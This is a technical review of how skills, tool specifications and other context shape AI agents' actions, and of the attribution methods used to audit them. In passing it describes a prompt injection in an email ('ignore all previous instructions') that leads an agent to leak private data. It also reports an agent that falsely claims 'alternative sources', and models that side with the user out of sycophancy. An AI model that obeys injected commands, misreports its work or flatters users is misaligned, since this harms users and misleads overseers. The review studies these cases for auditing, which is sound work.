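The other skills vary at random on both sides of the comparison, so on average they don't favor either. The score estimates a skill's average effect alongside a random selection of other skills from the library. That isn't quite its effect in the full library, because a mask keeps only about 41 of GPT-5.1's 103 skills.

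The method needs relatively few runs because each one provides information about every skill. Twelve masks and 15 tasks require 180 runs per model on each benchmark. Removing GPT-5.1's skills one at a time would take 1,545 runs, with each skill and task combination tried only once. The results don't carry over to another model, though, because each model has its own library and may react differently to the same rule. Methods that score a context from a single run try to avoid these repeated runs.

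### The noise in one score

The price of that economy is noise. The variance of a success-or-failure outcome is at most 1/4, which it reaches when both are equally likely. The variance of a score therefore has an upper bound:

variance ≤ 1/4 × (1/n₊ + 1/n₋)

With 12 masks and an inclusion rate of 0.4, a skill is present in 4.8 runs of each task on average and absent in 7.2. The bound on the standard deviation is then

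√(1/4 × (1/4.8 + 1/7.2)) ≈ 0.29

When a skill is included in five runs, one changed outcome shifts its score by 0.20. A true effect of 0.30 would be very large for one rule among a hundred, yet it is hardly bigger than the noise. Wang and colleagues calculate that their test would detect an effect of that size only 38.5% of the time. The detection rate would rise to 80% with 30 masks, which would require 450 runs, and to 98% with 50 masks, which would require 750.

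ASSAY summarizes each skill's 15 scores by their average, which indicates whether the skill helps overall, and their range, which indicates how much its effect depends on the task. One of GPT-5.1's skills tells the agent to check that names match contacts unambiguously before it requests a payment. Its average is −0.03, so a curator who looked only at averages would leave it alone. But it scores +0.50 on tasks about shared expenses, where names can be ambiguous, and −0.67 on tasks in a single app, where the check makes the agent consult irrelevant contacts.

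The explanation is plausible, but the range is weak evidence for it. If all 15 scores were pure noise with a standard deviation of 0.29, their range would be about 1.0 on average. The contact rule's range is 1.17, and it is an example selected from 103 skills. More than 90% of the skills have a range above 0.40, the threshold Wang and colleagues use for a skill whose effect varies. They concede that noise alone would put nearly every skill above it. The averages are more reliable. If the errors on different tasks are independent, the noise in an average is about 0.08, so an average of −0.03 is still indistinguishable from zero.

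### Choosing skills for each task

ASSAY then uses the scores to edit the library. It asks a model to split some skills with a wide range of scores into two versions with different conditions for use, and keeps a split only if the agent does no worse on the development tasks. It also deletes skills with an average score near zero and merges near-duplicates.

For each new task, ASSAY finds the eight most similar development tasks and predicts each skill's effect from a weighted average of its scores on them. It leaves out any skill with a predicted effect below −0.10. Averaging over eight tasks reduces the noise to about 0.10, so the cutoff is only one standard deviation below zero. Of the 287 cases in which a skill fell below the cutoff, only 4.2% did so with 95% confidence. ASSAY can tolerate many wrong removals because leaving out one useless or mildly useful rule does little damage. In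 GPT-5.1's runs, it usually dropped only five or six skills per task.

The table shows success rates on the harder of AppWorld's two test sets, which has 417 tasks.

| Model | No skills | ASSAY |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30.2% | 41.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 47.0% | 69.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.4% | 54.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.4% | 64.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 52.5% | 66.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.3% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.1% | 85.4% |

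GPT-5.1 had done worse with its original library than with no skills, at 49.9%, so editing turned a small loss into a clear gain. On a second benchmark, which simulates customer service for a shop, five of the seven models improved, while the scores of GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5 did not change.

Removing harmful text accounts for only part of these gains, because ASSAY also adds five hand-written templates with advice such as going through every page of a list. On the easier test set, GPT-5.1 rose from 61.9% to 67.9% with the templates, to 69.9% with the edited library, and to 77.4% once ASSAY chose skills for each task. The last step was the largest, at about 13 of 168 tasks.

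A shorter context alone might have produced that gain. To check, Wang and colleagues reversed the rule and left out the skills with the most positive scores. Success fell by 4.7 points, so the effect depends on which skills are removed. This control is also stronger evidence for the scores than the ranges are, because if the scores were pure noise, there would be no reason to expect the two rules to have opposite effects.

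### Presence and use in the same score

ASSAY loads the full text of every skill into the system prompt, so the agent never opens a skill as a separate step. A skill's score therefore combines the effect of having its text in the context with the effect of following it. Most of the contact rule's harm presumably came from the agent following it, since the agent spent steps on checks that the task didn't need.

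One of the paper's examples looks more like a presence effect. The agent had to buy a coffee grinder that fit on a small countertop, from a seller with a good rating. It ignored the size limit both without skills and with the full library, but succeeded when ASSAY left out two rules. One of those rules was about checking playback in Spotify, which the agent could hardly have followed while shopping on Amazon. However, this is a single task, and the Spotify rule's average score of −0.067 is within the noise.

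An experimenter could measure the effect of presence alone by randomly masking skill descriptions and preventing the agent from opening the skill bodies. The outcome could also be whether the agent takes a particular step, such as running the tests or opening an extra file, instead of whether it succeeds. With 12 masks, however, only very large effects would be detectable on any single task.

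## Scoring the parts of a context for a single action

Someone reviewing an agent's work often has just one recorded action and wants to know which text made it likely. Context attribution scores each part of the context by its effect on that action. Most methods alter the context and calculate the probability the model then assigns to the recorded action, so they don't need to run the agent again. They are good at finding a sentence that the model copied or obeyed. But most methods designed for agents don't separately score tool specifications and skill descriptions, which the harness loads at the start.

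### Leave-one-out

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the probability of a whole action, such as a tool call, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Leave-one-out removes one part of the context and measures how far the logarithm of that probability drops:

score of a part = log p(action | full context) − log p(action | context without the part)

Suppose the accounting office's agent began with a call to open the first invoice. If the model gives that call a probability of 0.30 with the invoice-check description in context and 0.12 without it, the description's score is ln(0.30 / 0.12) ≈ 0.92. A negative score would mean the description made the call less likely.

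Scoring each part takes one pass through the model, and the score has almost no sampling noise. But the score applies only to the exact text of the action. An agent that is going to look through eleven invoices could start with any of them, so a description can change the probability of one particular call without changing how likely the agent is to look through the invoices at all.

### Two descriptions with the same influence

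Leave-one-out misses the effect of redundant text because it removes only one item at a time. If either of two descriptions alone raises the probability of an action from 0.2 to 0.8, and both together also give 0.8, then removing one leaves the probability unchanged and each scores 0.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this by averaging over every order in which the parts could enter the context. A description that enters first raises the probability by 0.6, and one that enters second adds nothing. Each description is first in half of the orders, so its value is

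(0.6 + 0) / 2 = 0.3

The two values add up to the full 0.6. Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the probability of the action under every combination of parts. This is impractical for a real agent's context, so methods based on Shapley values have to approximate them.

### ContextCite

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "context attribution" and a method that removes many parts of the context at once. The method resembles ASSAY's random masks, but each mask needs only one probability calculation instead of a set of agent runs.

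1. **Draw random selections.** Each part, usually a sentence, stays in the context with a probability of one half.
2. **Score the original response.** For each selection, the method calculates the probability p of the response that the model gave with the full context, and converts it to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)).
3. **Fit a linear model.** The model predicts the log-odds from the parts that are present, and the weight of each part is its score:

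log-odds ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here v is 1 if the part is present and 0 if it isn't. ContextCite fits the weights with LASSO, which pushes small weights to zero, because usually only a few sentences matter for a given statement. It can therefore use fewer selections than there are parts. In one example, it used 32 for a context of 98 sentences.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on question answering and news summaries with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. With 32 selections, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out and three methods that need less compute. When a planted prompt injection succeeded, ContextCite ranked it as the most influential part of the context more than 95% of the time.

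An injected command is easy for ContextCite to identify because that one sentence accounts for most of the response. An unopened skill's description probably has a much weaker influence, and ContextCite's LASSO regression may set its weight to zero. A score of zero is therefore poor evidence that a description had no influence.

Random removal also works less well when many parts of the context are redundant. With the two descriptions above, a plain linear fit to the probabilities would give each one 0.3, the same as its Shapley value. With five such descriptions, each would matter only when the other four were absent, which happens in one selection out of 16, so the fit would give each one 0.6 / 16 ≈ 0.04, compared with a Shapley value of 0.12. An agent with many similar skills could easily have this problem.

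### Learning which attention heads to trust

A transformer already calculates attention weights as it writes, so using them to score parts of the context takes little extra computation. However, averaging them over all heads gives unreliable scores. In the ContextCite tests, averaging came close to ContextCite's results on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, let the method learn which heads are informative. Their method, AT2, gives each head a coefficient:

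score of a part = sum over heads of (coefficient × attention from the response to the part)

AT2 learns the coefficients once per model, using 32 random removals on each of 2,000 examples, which takes about 64,000 passes through the model. Scoring a new response then takes less than half the time of a single pass, and the scores are about as good as those from fitting a new linear model to many removals for each response.

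During training, AT2 hides tokens from the model's attention instead of deleting them. Hiding tokens harmed models in the experiments with hidden filler, but AT2 hides scattered single tokens rather than one long stretch, so the harm is probably small. Hiding a whole catalog of tools would be riskier.

### Influence that passes through the agent's reasoning

Agents usually reason before they act, which creates a problem for all scores that relate an action directly to the context. Suppose the office's agent writes, "I should check the totals first," and then opens an invoice. Once that sentence is in the context, the agent is nearly certain to open the invoice with or without the invoice-check description. Leave-one-out would score the description near zero, even if the description was the reason the agent wrote the sentence.

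CAGE, a method that Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, developed, also scores the steps in between. For each sentence the model generates, it divides a total influence of 1 among all the earlier sentences, including the model's own. It then traces the influence back to the prompt. Suppose the call gets 0.90 of its influence from the reasoning sentence and 0.02 directly from the description, and the reasoning sentence gets 0.50 of its influence from the description. The description's total share of the call is then

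0.02 + 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.47

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on four small models. On math problems with unrelated sentences mixed in, they measured how many of the needed sentences received a roughly even share of the influence. CAGE did better than direct scores in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average improvement of 40%.

CAGE sets negative influences to zero, so it can't identify text that made an action less likely. The shares also always add up to 1, so they don't show whether the context had much influence. Removing the description and letting the agent reason again from the start is more direct, but it requires repeated runs.

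### Revealing a trace piece by piece

*The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method designed specifically for agents. It first finds which steps in a trace made the final action more likely, then which sentences within those steps did.

1. **Divide the trace.** Each component is one thing the agent received, such as a message or tool result, or one thing it produced, such as a thought or tool call.
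2. **Reveal the components in order.** After each one, the method calculates the log-probability of the action that the agent eventually took.
3. **Record the temporal gain.** A component's gain is the log-probability after it appears minus the log-probability just before.
4. **Score the sentences.** Within the components that have the largest gains, each sentence gets a score for drop and a score for hold, and the method adds the two.

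Drop is leave-one-out for a sentence, calculated on the trace up to and including its component. Hold compares the probability of the action given the sentence alone with its probability given that whole stretch of the trace:

drop = log p(action | trace so far) − log p(action | trace so far without the sentence)

hold = log p(action | sentence alone) − log p(action | trace so far)

When the two are added, the probability given the trace so far cancels out:

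drop + hold = log p(action | sentence alone) − log p(action | trace so far without the sentence)

This partly solves the problem of redundant text. If the two descriptions above were sentences in one component, each would score ln(0.8 / 0.8) = 0, while an irrelevant sentence next to them would score ln(0.2 / 0.8) ≈ −1.39. Leave-one-out would give all three a score of 0.

But the combined score favors sentences that can produce the action by themselves, such as an injected command that spells it out. The invoice-check description can't do this, however much it contributed when the rest of the context was there. Without the request and the list of files, a model would hardly ever write a call to open that particular invoice.

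### Evidence from eight traces

Qian and colleagues tested the method on eight traces, all from Llama 3.1 70B, and used the same model to calculate the scores. They designed seven of the cases and took the eighth from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants.

In one case, an agent told to be extremely frugal recommends a $1,000 chair. The largest gain comes from an earlier message in which the user reports that an expensive laptop had helped them earn $800. In another, an agent asked to read an email leaks private information, and the method traces this to a command in the email to ignore all previous instructions. In a third, an agent fails to find a report, claims to have used "alternative sources" and writes a training manual anyway. The user's request, which had described the report's contents, scores higher than any search result.

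These explanations are plausible, but a careful reader of the traces would probably have reached most of them without the scores. The quantitative test has the same limitation, because it checks the scores against readers' judgments. Five people marked the sentences they thought most likely to have contributed to each action, and the researchers kept those that all five marked. Drop and hold's top-ranked sentence was one of these 93.75% of the time, compared with 81.25% for both leave-one-out and ContextCite. These rates match 15 and 13 hits out of 16, so the lead may come from just two cases.

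This kind of test can't show whether a method finds influences that people don't expect. If a remark about penguins caused an agent to skip a check, the annotators would probably not have marked it, and the test would count a method that correctly identified the remark as wrong.

### Where the influence of the initial text goes

The formula for temporal gain starts at the second component, because the first has nothing before it to compare with. So text that a harness loads at the start can become part of the baseline. The list of component types covers user messages, thoughts, tool calls, tool results and memory, but not system prompts or tool specifications.

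The paper is inconsistent about this. A later formula includes a score for the first component, and the user's request in Step 1 scores highest in two of the eight cases. The system prompt may have come before Step 1 and served as the baseline, or the request may have been scored together with everything loaded alongside it. Under either explanation, a tool specification or skill description would have no score of its own.

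Its influence doesn't disappear from the calculation, though. It can show up in the scores of later components. Suppose the office's model gives the call to open the first invoice these probabilities as the trace is revealed:

| Revealed so far | With the invoice-check description | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Initial text | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Initial text and request | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Initial text, request and list of files | 0.30 | 0.12 |

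With the description, the request's gain is ln(0.05 / 0.001) ≈ 3.91 and the file list's gain is ln(0.30 / 0.05) ≈ 1.79. Without the description, the file list's gain is the same, but the request's gain is only 3.00. The request's score includes the description's influence of about 0.92, because the description has an effect only once there is a request about invoices. A reviewer would conclude that the user's wording led the agent to open the invoice.

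### Asking about one aspect of an action

One action can have several explanations. An airline's agent may cancel a reservation because a policy allows it and the customer has confirmed, and may take the reservation number from an earlier message. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the auditor state a question, such as which policy governed the action or where a value came from.

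The method uses small open models and needs nothing from the agent's own model except the trace. It gives a small model a choice between the recorded action and an alternative that lacks the aspect in question, such as acting without committing to the reservation number. It then measures how sensitive the choice is to each token in the trace, gives more weight to tokens similar in meaning to the question, and combines the results for each step. Three small models rank the steps. If their top-ranked steps differ, a fourth model chooses from their leading candidates.

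The researchers built a benchmark of 1,396 questions about traces from simulated customer service and other office tasks. On 1,041 test questions about GPT-4.1's actions, the system identified the correct source 64.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the models given only the trace and the question, did so 60.4% of the time. The confidence intervals overlap, and the results vary greatly by question type.

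| Question | Small models | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Which policy governed the action? | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| Where did a value come from? | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| Which earlier failure led to the action? | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| What led to the unsafe action? | 94.8% | 98.8% |

The candidates are normally steps in the trace, but for questions about policy, the researchers split the policy in the system prompt into clauses and let the method choose among them. The study therefore scores some text that was loaded at the start, with good results. In one example, the method correctly picked the rule that an agent must get explicit confirmation before updating a customer's address, while Sonnet picked a general statement of what the agent can do.

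In Liu and colleagues' benchmark, the correct clause is the one a reader would cite as the reason for the action, and it's already clear from the question that the answer is a policy. The benchmark doesn't test whether an unused tool or an unopened skill influenced the agent. Liu and colleagues distinguish their task from finding the internal cause of the acting model's behavior.

The study also compares older methods, using the same small models to calculate the scores. The table shows how often each method ranked the correct source first.

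| Small model | Leave-one-out | ContextCite | Temporal gain | Query-conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 45.2% | 42.4% | 25.9% | 37.8% |
| Granite 3.3-2B | 32.5% | 37.6% | 0.1% | 57.3% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 34.3% | 36.9% | 6.5% | 53.5% |

The older methods are at a disadvantage because they don't receive the question, so they must give the same ranking for every question about an action. Temporal gain did worst by far. With Granite, it ranked the correct source first in 0.1% of cases but in the top three in 41.9%, so the wrong kind of step must have come first almost every time. This could happen if the method measures the first piece of text against an empty context. Almost any opening text would then have a huge gain, because it indicates what sort of conversation this is. In that case, adding a score for the first component would not solve the problem of the initial text.

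### TRACE and the agent's stated reasons

*TRACE* (Zhao, Misra and Pandey, 2026) looks for faults in an agent's prompts, tool descriptions, skills and knowledge base without calculating probabilities. After a user shows dissatisfaction, one model reads the trace backwards from the faulty answer and names the step where the error began. It relies mainly on the agent's own reasoning, where phrases such as "According to the KB" point to a source, and doesn't open the files that the agent had in context. A second model then opens the suspected files, compares them with other sources and recommends a correction.

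On 60 synthetic traces with planted faults, TRACE reportedly identified the right step 72.7% of the time and recommended the right kind of change to the right file 82% of the time. The 82% figure is higher because the second model often corrects the first model's mistakes. The 72.7% figure can't be a simple share of 60 traces, since 43 traces would be 71.7% and 44 would be 73.3%.

TRACE considers text loaded at the start, including system prompts and tool descriptions, and the second model could come across a faulty description that the agent never mentioned. But the search begins with what the agent wrote, and an agent has no obvious reason to mention a skill it didn't open. In Hu and colleagues' test, models' claims about which skills they had used were unreliable, although those models were answering a question afterwards, not reasoning during a task. TRACE also wouldn't examine the office's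 agent if it renamed the files correctly after its unnecessary checks, because the user would have nothing to complain about.

### Splitting up the initial context

A fairly simple repair would be to treat the initial context as many parts instead of one, and to score each tool specification, skill description, paragraph of a context file and item of metadata separately. The method would remove parts of the initial text while leaving the user's request and the later steps in place. In the accounting office, the description would get its score of 0.92, which temporal gain had added to the request.

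Revealing the parts one at a time wouldn't work as well, because the order of descriptions in a system prompt is often arbitrary. If two descriptions are redundant, temporal gain credits only the first, and leave-one-out gives both zero. It is safer to remove whole groups first, such as all the skill descriptions or all the tools the agent didn't call, and then divide any group whose removal makes a difference. For an agent with 50 tools and 20 skills, leave-one-out alone would take 70 passes and still miss redundant descriptions.

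Tools that the agent did call are harder to test this way. Removing a tool's specification but leaving its earlier calls in the trace gives the model a conversation that could hardly have occurred, and the change in probability may reflect that. The method should also score the agent's first lines of reasoning, not only the action, for the reason CAGE illustrates. Liu and colleagues' policy clauses show that the splitting is practical, but none of these studies tested it on tools and skills that an agent never used.

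### Checking the scores

Two standard checks compare scores with the effect of removing text. One, the *top-k drop*, removes the k highest-scoring parts and measures how far the log-probability of the original response falls. A larger fall means the scoring method found more influential parts. With the two redundant descriptions, the drop is 0 for k = 1 and ln(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 1.39 for k = 2, so it helps to check more than one value of k.

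The *linear datamodeling score* tests all the scores, not just the highest. To calculate it, researchers remove random sets of parts, add up the scores of the parts that remain, and compute the rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities after each removal. A correlation of 1 means the sums rank all the removals correctly. ContextCite does well on this test partly because it was designed to predict the effects of random removals.

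These checks are better suited than human labels to text that an agent never visibly used, because they don't depend on anyone's opinion of what should have mattered. But they are limited when the model already had the information before reading the text.

### When the model already knew the answer

A passage gets a low score if it supports an answer the model would have given anyway, because removing it changes little. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested this on 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. Each question came with six passages, three from documents on which the researchers then trained the model and three from documents they held back. They compared the scores from four methods, including ContextCite, before and after the training.

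After training, scores shifted downwards for the three methods based on the probability of the response, and the rankings changed too. Agreement between the rankings before and after was only 0.34 to 0.56, depending on the method and model, where 1 means identical rankings. Two unrelated rankings of six passages would score about 0.33 on average, so for some of the methods the agreement was little better than chance. But if most passages had almost no influence to begin with, their order would be largely noise, and rankings could disagree even without the training.

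The researchers also used the scores to guess whether a passage's content was already in the model's weights, but were right at most 52% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The top-k drop and the linear datamodeling score can't reveal this problem because they also rely on removing text. A method can do well on both while giving a supporting passage a score near zero.

Trinh and colleagues treat the low scores as a failure, which they are for someone who wants to verify an answer. But if the question is which text changed the agent's action, a low score is correct. An agent that would have run the tests anyway wasn't influenced by a line in AGENTS.md recommending them, even though it did what the line recommends. A low score doesn't prove that the text was irrelevant, however, because the text may have repeated something elsewhere in the context or in the model's weights.

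### What the methods need from the model

| Method | Needed from the agent's model | Calculation for one action |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Probability of the recorded action | One pass per part, plus one with the full context |
| ContextCite | Probability of the recorded action | 32 passes or more |
| Temporal gain | Probability of the recorded action | One pass per component |
| Drop and hold | Probability of the recorded action | Two passes per sentence, plus one per component |
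| AT2 | Attention weights | Less than half a pass, after training |
| Query-conditioned attribution | The trace | Two forward passes and one backward pass in each small model |
| TRACE | The trace, including the reasoning | One model call to find the step, then a search of the files |

The first four methods need the probability of a fixed action under a changed context. The provider of a closed model may not return any probabilities, or may return them only for the tokens the model has just generated, which isn't enough if the changed context leads the model to take a different action. AT2 needs even more access because it uses the model's internal attention weights. CAGE needs the same access as the method it builds on.

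A small open model can stand in for the closed one, as in Liu and colleagues' system. The stand-in doesn't have to behave like the agent's model to do well on their benchmark. Granite 3.3-2B often chose different actions from Qwen3.5-9B, yet it ranked the annotated sources for Qwen3.5-9B's actions better than Qwen3.5-9B did itself. This result makes sense if the aim is to find the evidence a reader would cite, but a stand-in is a poor basis for judging the influence of unused text, because two models can react differently to the same text, as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast did to an unneeded tool. Without access to probabilities, a reviewer has to remove the text and run the agent itself enough times to estimate how often the action occurs.

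## Designing agents with less in their context

Designers can shrink an agent's context in six main ways. All six can save tokens, but the effect on success varies widely between models, and some current models do as well with 128 tools as with 8. Each also requires choosing what the agent receives, and a bad choice can do more harm than the extra text did.

| Option | What leaves the context | What stays loaded |
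|---|---|---|
| Fewer tools | Whole tool specifications | The remaining specifications |
| Tools found by search | Most specifications, until the agent looks for them | A search tool, the most-used tools, and usually the names of the rest |
| Skills opened on demand | Skill bodies | Every skill's name and description |
| Shorter descriptions | Part of each description | Every tool's name, arguments and main purpose |
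| Separate agents | Tools, files and steps that belong to another agent's work | A description of each helper agent and the summary it returns |
| Decision in a fresh context | Everything except selected facts | Those facts and the question |

### Fewer tools

The specifications of a large tool catalog can fill most of an agent's context. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026) describes a deployment at PayPal where the specifications of all the tools take up 140,200 tokens, or 70% of a 200,000-token window. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting agents to outside services, which offer their tools through servers.

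Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* (2025) names the problem of reasonable tools or agents making each other less effective when they are present together. In its example, a team of agents that gains a set of GitHub tools has to choose between those tools, the website and the command line for every GitHub task, and a change made through one may not show up in another. Microsoft's researchers also examined 1,470 MCP servers. Most had four tools or fewer, but the largest had 256, and 775 tools shared a name with a tool on another server. The name "search" appeared on 32 servers. The researchers identified where agents could get confused, but they didn't measure how often this happens.

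*ToolBottleneckBench* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured how a longer tool list affected 21 combinations of model and provider. The tasks used made-up accounting, email, file and calendar records. The researchers increased the number of tools from 8 to 128 and always included the ones the agent needed. The added tools were near copies for a different workspace, region or collection, and the prompt explained how to recognize the right ones.

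Success fell by an average of 17.5 points when the full list stayed in the context. It fell by 12.3 points when the harness removed the surplus tools after the agent's first call to a correct one. The averages conceal very different results:

| Model | Change, full list kept | Change, list cut after first correct call | Runs cut off by the response limit (128 tools, list cut) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0% |
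| Claude Opus 5.5 | +1.4 | 0.0 | 0.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −2.8 | −7.6 | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −16.7 | +2.8 | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −50.0 | −52.1 | 67.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | −59.7 | −53.5 | 56.2% |

The harness limited each response to 1,024 tokens, including reasoning for many models. With 128 tools listed, 411 runs hit this limit, and 391 of those ended before the agent had called a tool. The longer list harmed those 391 runs just by being in the context, so this is a presence effect. The list seems to have made some models write more before acting, whereas passages from Shakespeare made models reason less.

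When Xu and colleagues raised the limit to 16,384 tokens for the six worst-affected models, the average loss fell from 43.7 points to 2.7. A designer could therefore raise the limit instead of removing tools. The researchers tested the higher limit only with the list that shrinks after the first correct call, so it may not help a model like GPT-5.6 Luna, which lost accuracy only when the full list stayed.

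In *Beyond Plain MCP*, Rai (2026) tested a smaller catalog of 42 tools on three open-weight models. A router, a small separate model, picked a few tools for each of 119 tasks, which reduced token use by 38% to 52%. Nemotron 3 Nano, the weakest of the three, solved 56.3% of the tasks with the router and 36.1% with all 42 tools. With the router, Gemma 4's success rate stayed at 86.6%, and Qwen3.8 solved four fewer tasks. So even 42 tools can be too many for a weak model, while the only benefit of a shorter list for a stronger model may be lower token use.

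### Tools found by search

With tool search, the agent can still reach the whole catalog, but most specifications start outside the context.

1. **Hold back the specifications.** The harness loads a search tool and a few common tools.
2. **Search.** When the agent needs something else, it searches the names, descriptions and arguments of the other tools.
3. **Load the matches.** The harness adds the best matches to the context in full, up to five by default in Anthropic's agent software. They stay there for later steps, but may disappear if the harness compresses a long conversation.

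Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, from November 2025, gives an example with more than 50 tools, in which tool search reduced the context used before any work began from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. In Anthropic's internal tests with large sets of tools, tool search raised accuracy from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5. The post doesn't give the number of tasks or runs.

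The newer of those two models gained less. In a later result from OpenAI, reported by VentureBeat, tool search left GPT-5.4's accuracy unchanged on 250 tasks with 36 MCP servers connected, while reducing its token use by 47%. According to Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, Claude gets worse at choosing tools once it has more than 30 to 50. Opus 5.5 had no such trouble with 128 tools in Xu and colleagues' test, although the prompt told it how to recognize the right ones.

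Tool search still leaves some information about unused tools in an agent's context. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), tool names and server instructions still load when a session starts, and some older models and deployments load every tool's specification. GPT-5.4 also receives a short list of its tools. A name such as "check_invoice_totals" could influence an agent much as a description does, but none of these tests measured the effect of names alone.

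Harnesses also differ in when they hold tools back. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that Hermes does so only when the tools' specifications would exceed 10% of the context window. Mistral Vibe's "defer_mcp" setting only delays the connection to MCP servers, and the model receives every tool once they connect.

### Skills opened on demand

Skills are already designed to be opened on demand, which can keep a lot of text out of the context because a skill's body may run to several pages. But the descriptions stay loaded, often along with the conditions for using each skill, as *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes. Opening skills on demand therefore can't prevent unopened skills from affecting what the agent does.

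The experiment with 1,000 irrelevant skills showed that the descriptions alone can be a burden. To keep descriptions out of the context too, a designer can uninstall skills, put them behind a search tool, or choose a set for each task, as ASSAY does.

### Shorter descriptions

Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, examined the descriptions of 856 tools on 103 servers. Using language models as judges, they found that 97.1% of the descriptions had at least one fault and 56% didn't state the tool's purpose clearly. They then had a model write fuller descriptions covering each tool's purpose, guidelines for use, limitations, arguments and examples, and tested these on a benchmark of 231 tasks.

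| Model | Success, original → fuller descriptions | Average steps, original → fuller descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.2% → 29.4% | 5.2 → 8.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 19.9% → 26.0% | 7.8 → 14.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 24.7% → 25.3% | 7.3 → 14.8 |
| Qwen3-Next | 15.6% → 21.2% | 9.5 → 7.0 |

With the fuller descriptions, success rose by a median of 5.85 points and the number of steps by a median of 67%. The increase in steps is less certain than it looks, because for the first three models Hasan and colleagues ran only the fuller descriptions and took the figures for the original ones from an earlier study. Qwen3-Next, the only model they ran both ways, took fewer steps with the fuller descriptions. But its descriptions left out the examples and the explanations of arguments to save space, so the shorter text might also be the reason.

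Models solved fewer tasks in 4 of the 24 pairings of a model with a type of task. In three of those, the drop was a single task. In the fourth, GLM-4.5 solved 10 of 55 web search tasks instead of 15.

Shorter versions of the new descriptions often kept the benefit of the full ones. On financial tasks, GPT-4.1 succeeded 40.0% of the time with the original descriptions, 57.5% with the full new ones and 67.5% with only the purpose and guidelines. On map and navigation tasks, the full version did best, at 31.0%, compared with 17.8% to 26.7% for the shorter ones. Leaving out the examples made no significant difference in the five pairings tested. The best short version varied, and the researchers chose it using the same tasks on which they compared the versions, so part of its lead is probably luck.

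Changing every description at once also combines the effects of tools the agent called with those of tools it ignored, but the result is still useful for deciding what to cut. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) found that inaccuracies and poor explanations of a tool's function had the largest effects on which tool a model chose. A short description should therefore still say accurately what the tool does, and examples are a reasonable first thing to remove.

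### Gathering information in a separate context

A lead agent can give part of a task to a helper agent with its own context. The helper may read tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000, according to *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a set of notes on Anthropic's posts. The lead agent never receives the pages the helper rejected or the specifications of tools that only the helper has.

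The lead agent needs to know what each helper is for, which adds some text to its context. If several helpers can do the same job, this design can also cause the interference Microsoft describes. A helper's summary can carry a bias from the helper's context into the lead agent's. The notes contain no measurements of how separate agents affect decisions.

An agent can also keep data out of its context by processing it with a script. In Anthropic's example, an agent has to find which employees exceeded their travel budgets. It writes a program that adds up more than 2,000 expense items and returns only the names and totals of those who overspent, so the agent doesn't have to read the items itself. On complex research tasks, this method reduced average token use from 43,588 to 27,297. Accuracy in finding internal information rose slightly, from 25.6% to 28.5%.

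Rai combined scripts with tool search and compared this combination with loading all 42 tools. Token use fell by 70–90%. The success rate rose from 85.7% to 99.2% for Qwen3.8 and from 36.1% to 55.5% for Nemotron, while Gemma's gain was too small to distinguish from chance. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from loading fewer specifications and how much from keeping tool results out of the context.

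### Making the decision in a fresh context

An agent may need some information to gather the facts but not to make a decision based on them. It can then pass only the relevant facts to a fresh copy of the model, which decides without seeing the rest. Christian and Mazor call this self-blinding, and in their tests on race and gender it worked much better than telling the model to ignore those details.

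The original text has to be absent from the context in which the model decides, because adding a cleaned-up version isn't enough. In one condition, the conversation contained the original description of a person and then a version without race or gender, and the prompt asked the model to consider only the second. Average differences between groups were no longer significant, but GPT-4.1's individual answers were further from its uninformed ones than with no intervention. The average distance was 7.25 on the log-odds scale, compared with 3.85 with no intervention.

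The researchers also tested 60 disputes, such as one between roommates over cleaning. Each prompt included both sides' accounts, and only the labels showed which side was the user's. Both GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B favored the user on average. When GPT-4.1 was prompted not to be sycophantic, it overcorrected and favored the other person.

A fresh copy of the model received the same accounts labeled with random letters, such as "Person D" and "Person Q". GPT-4.1 adopted the copy's verdict 83% of the time when it favored the user and 76% of the time when it didn't. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic. A simpler possibility is that the model giving the final answer still had the original labels in its context and was influenced by them. Either way, a designer gets the full benefit by using the copy's verdict as the decision instead of returning it to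 the original model as advice.

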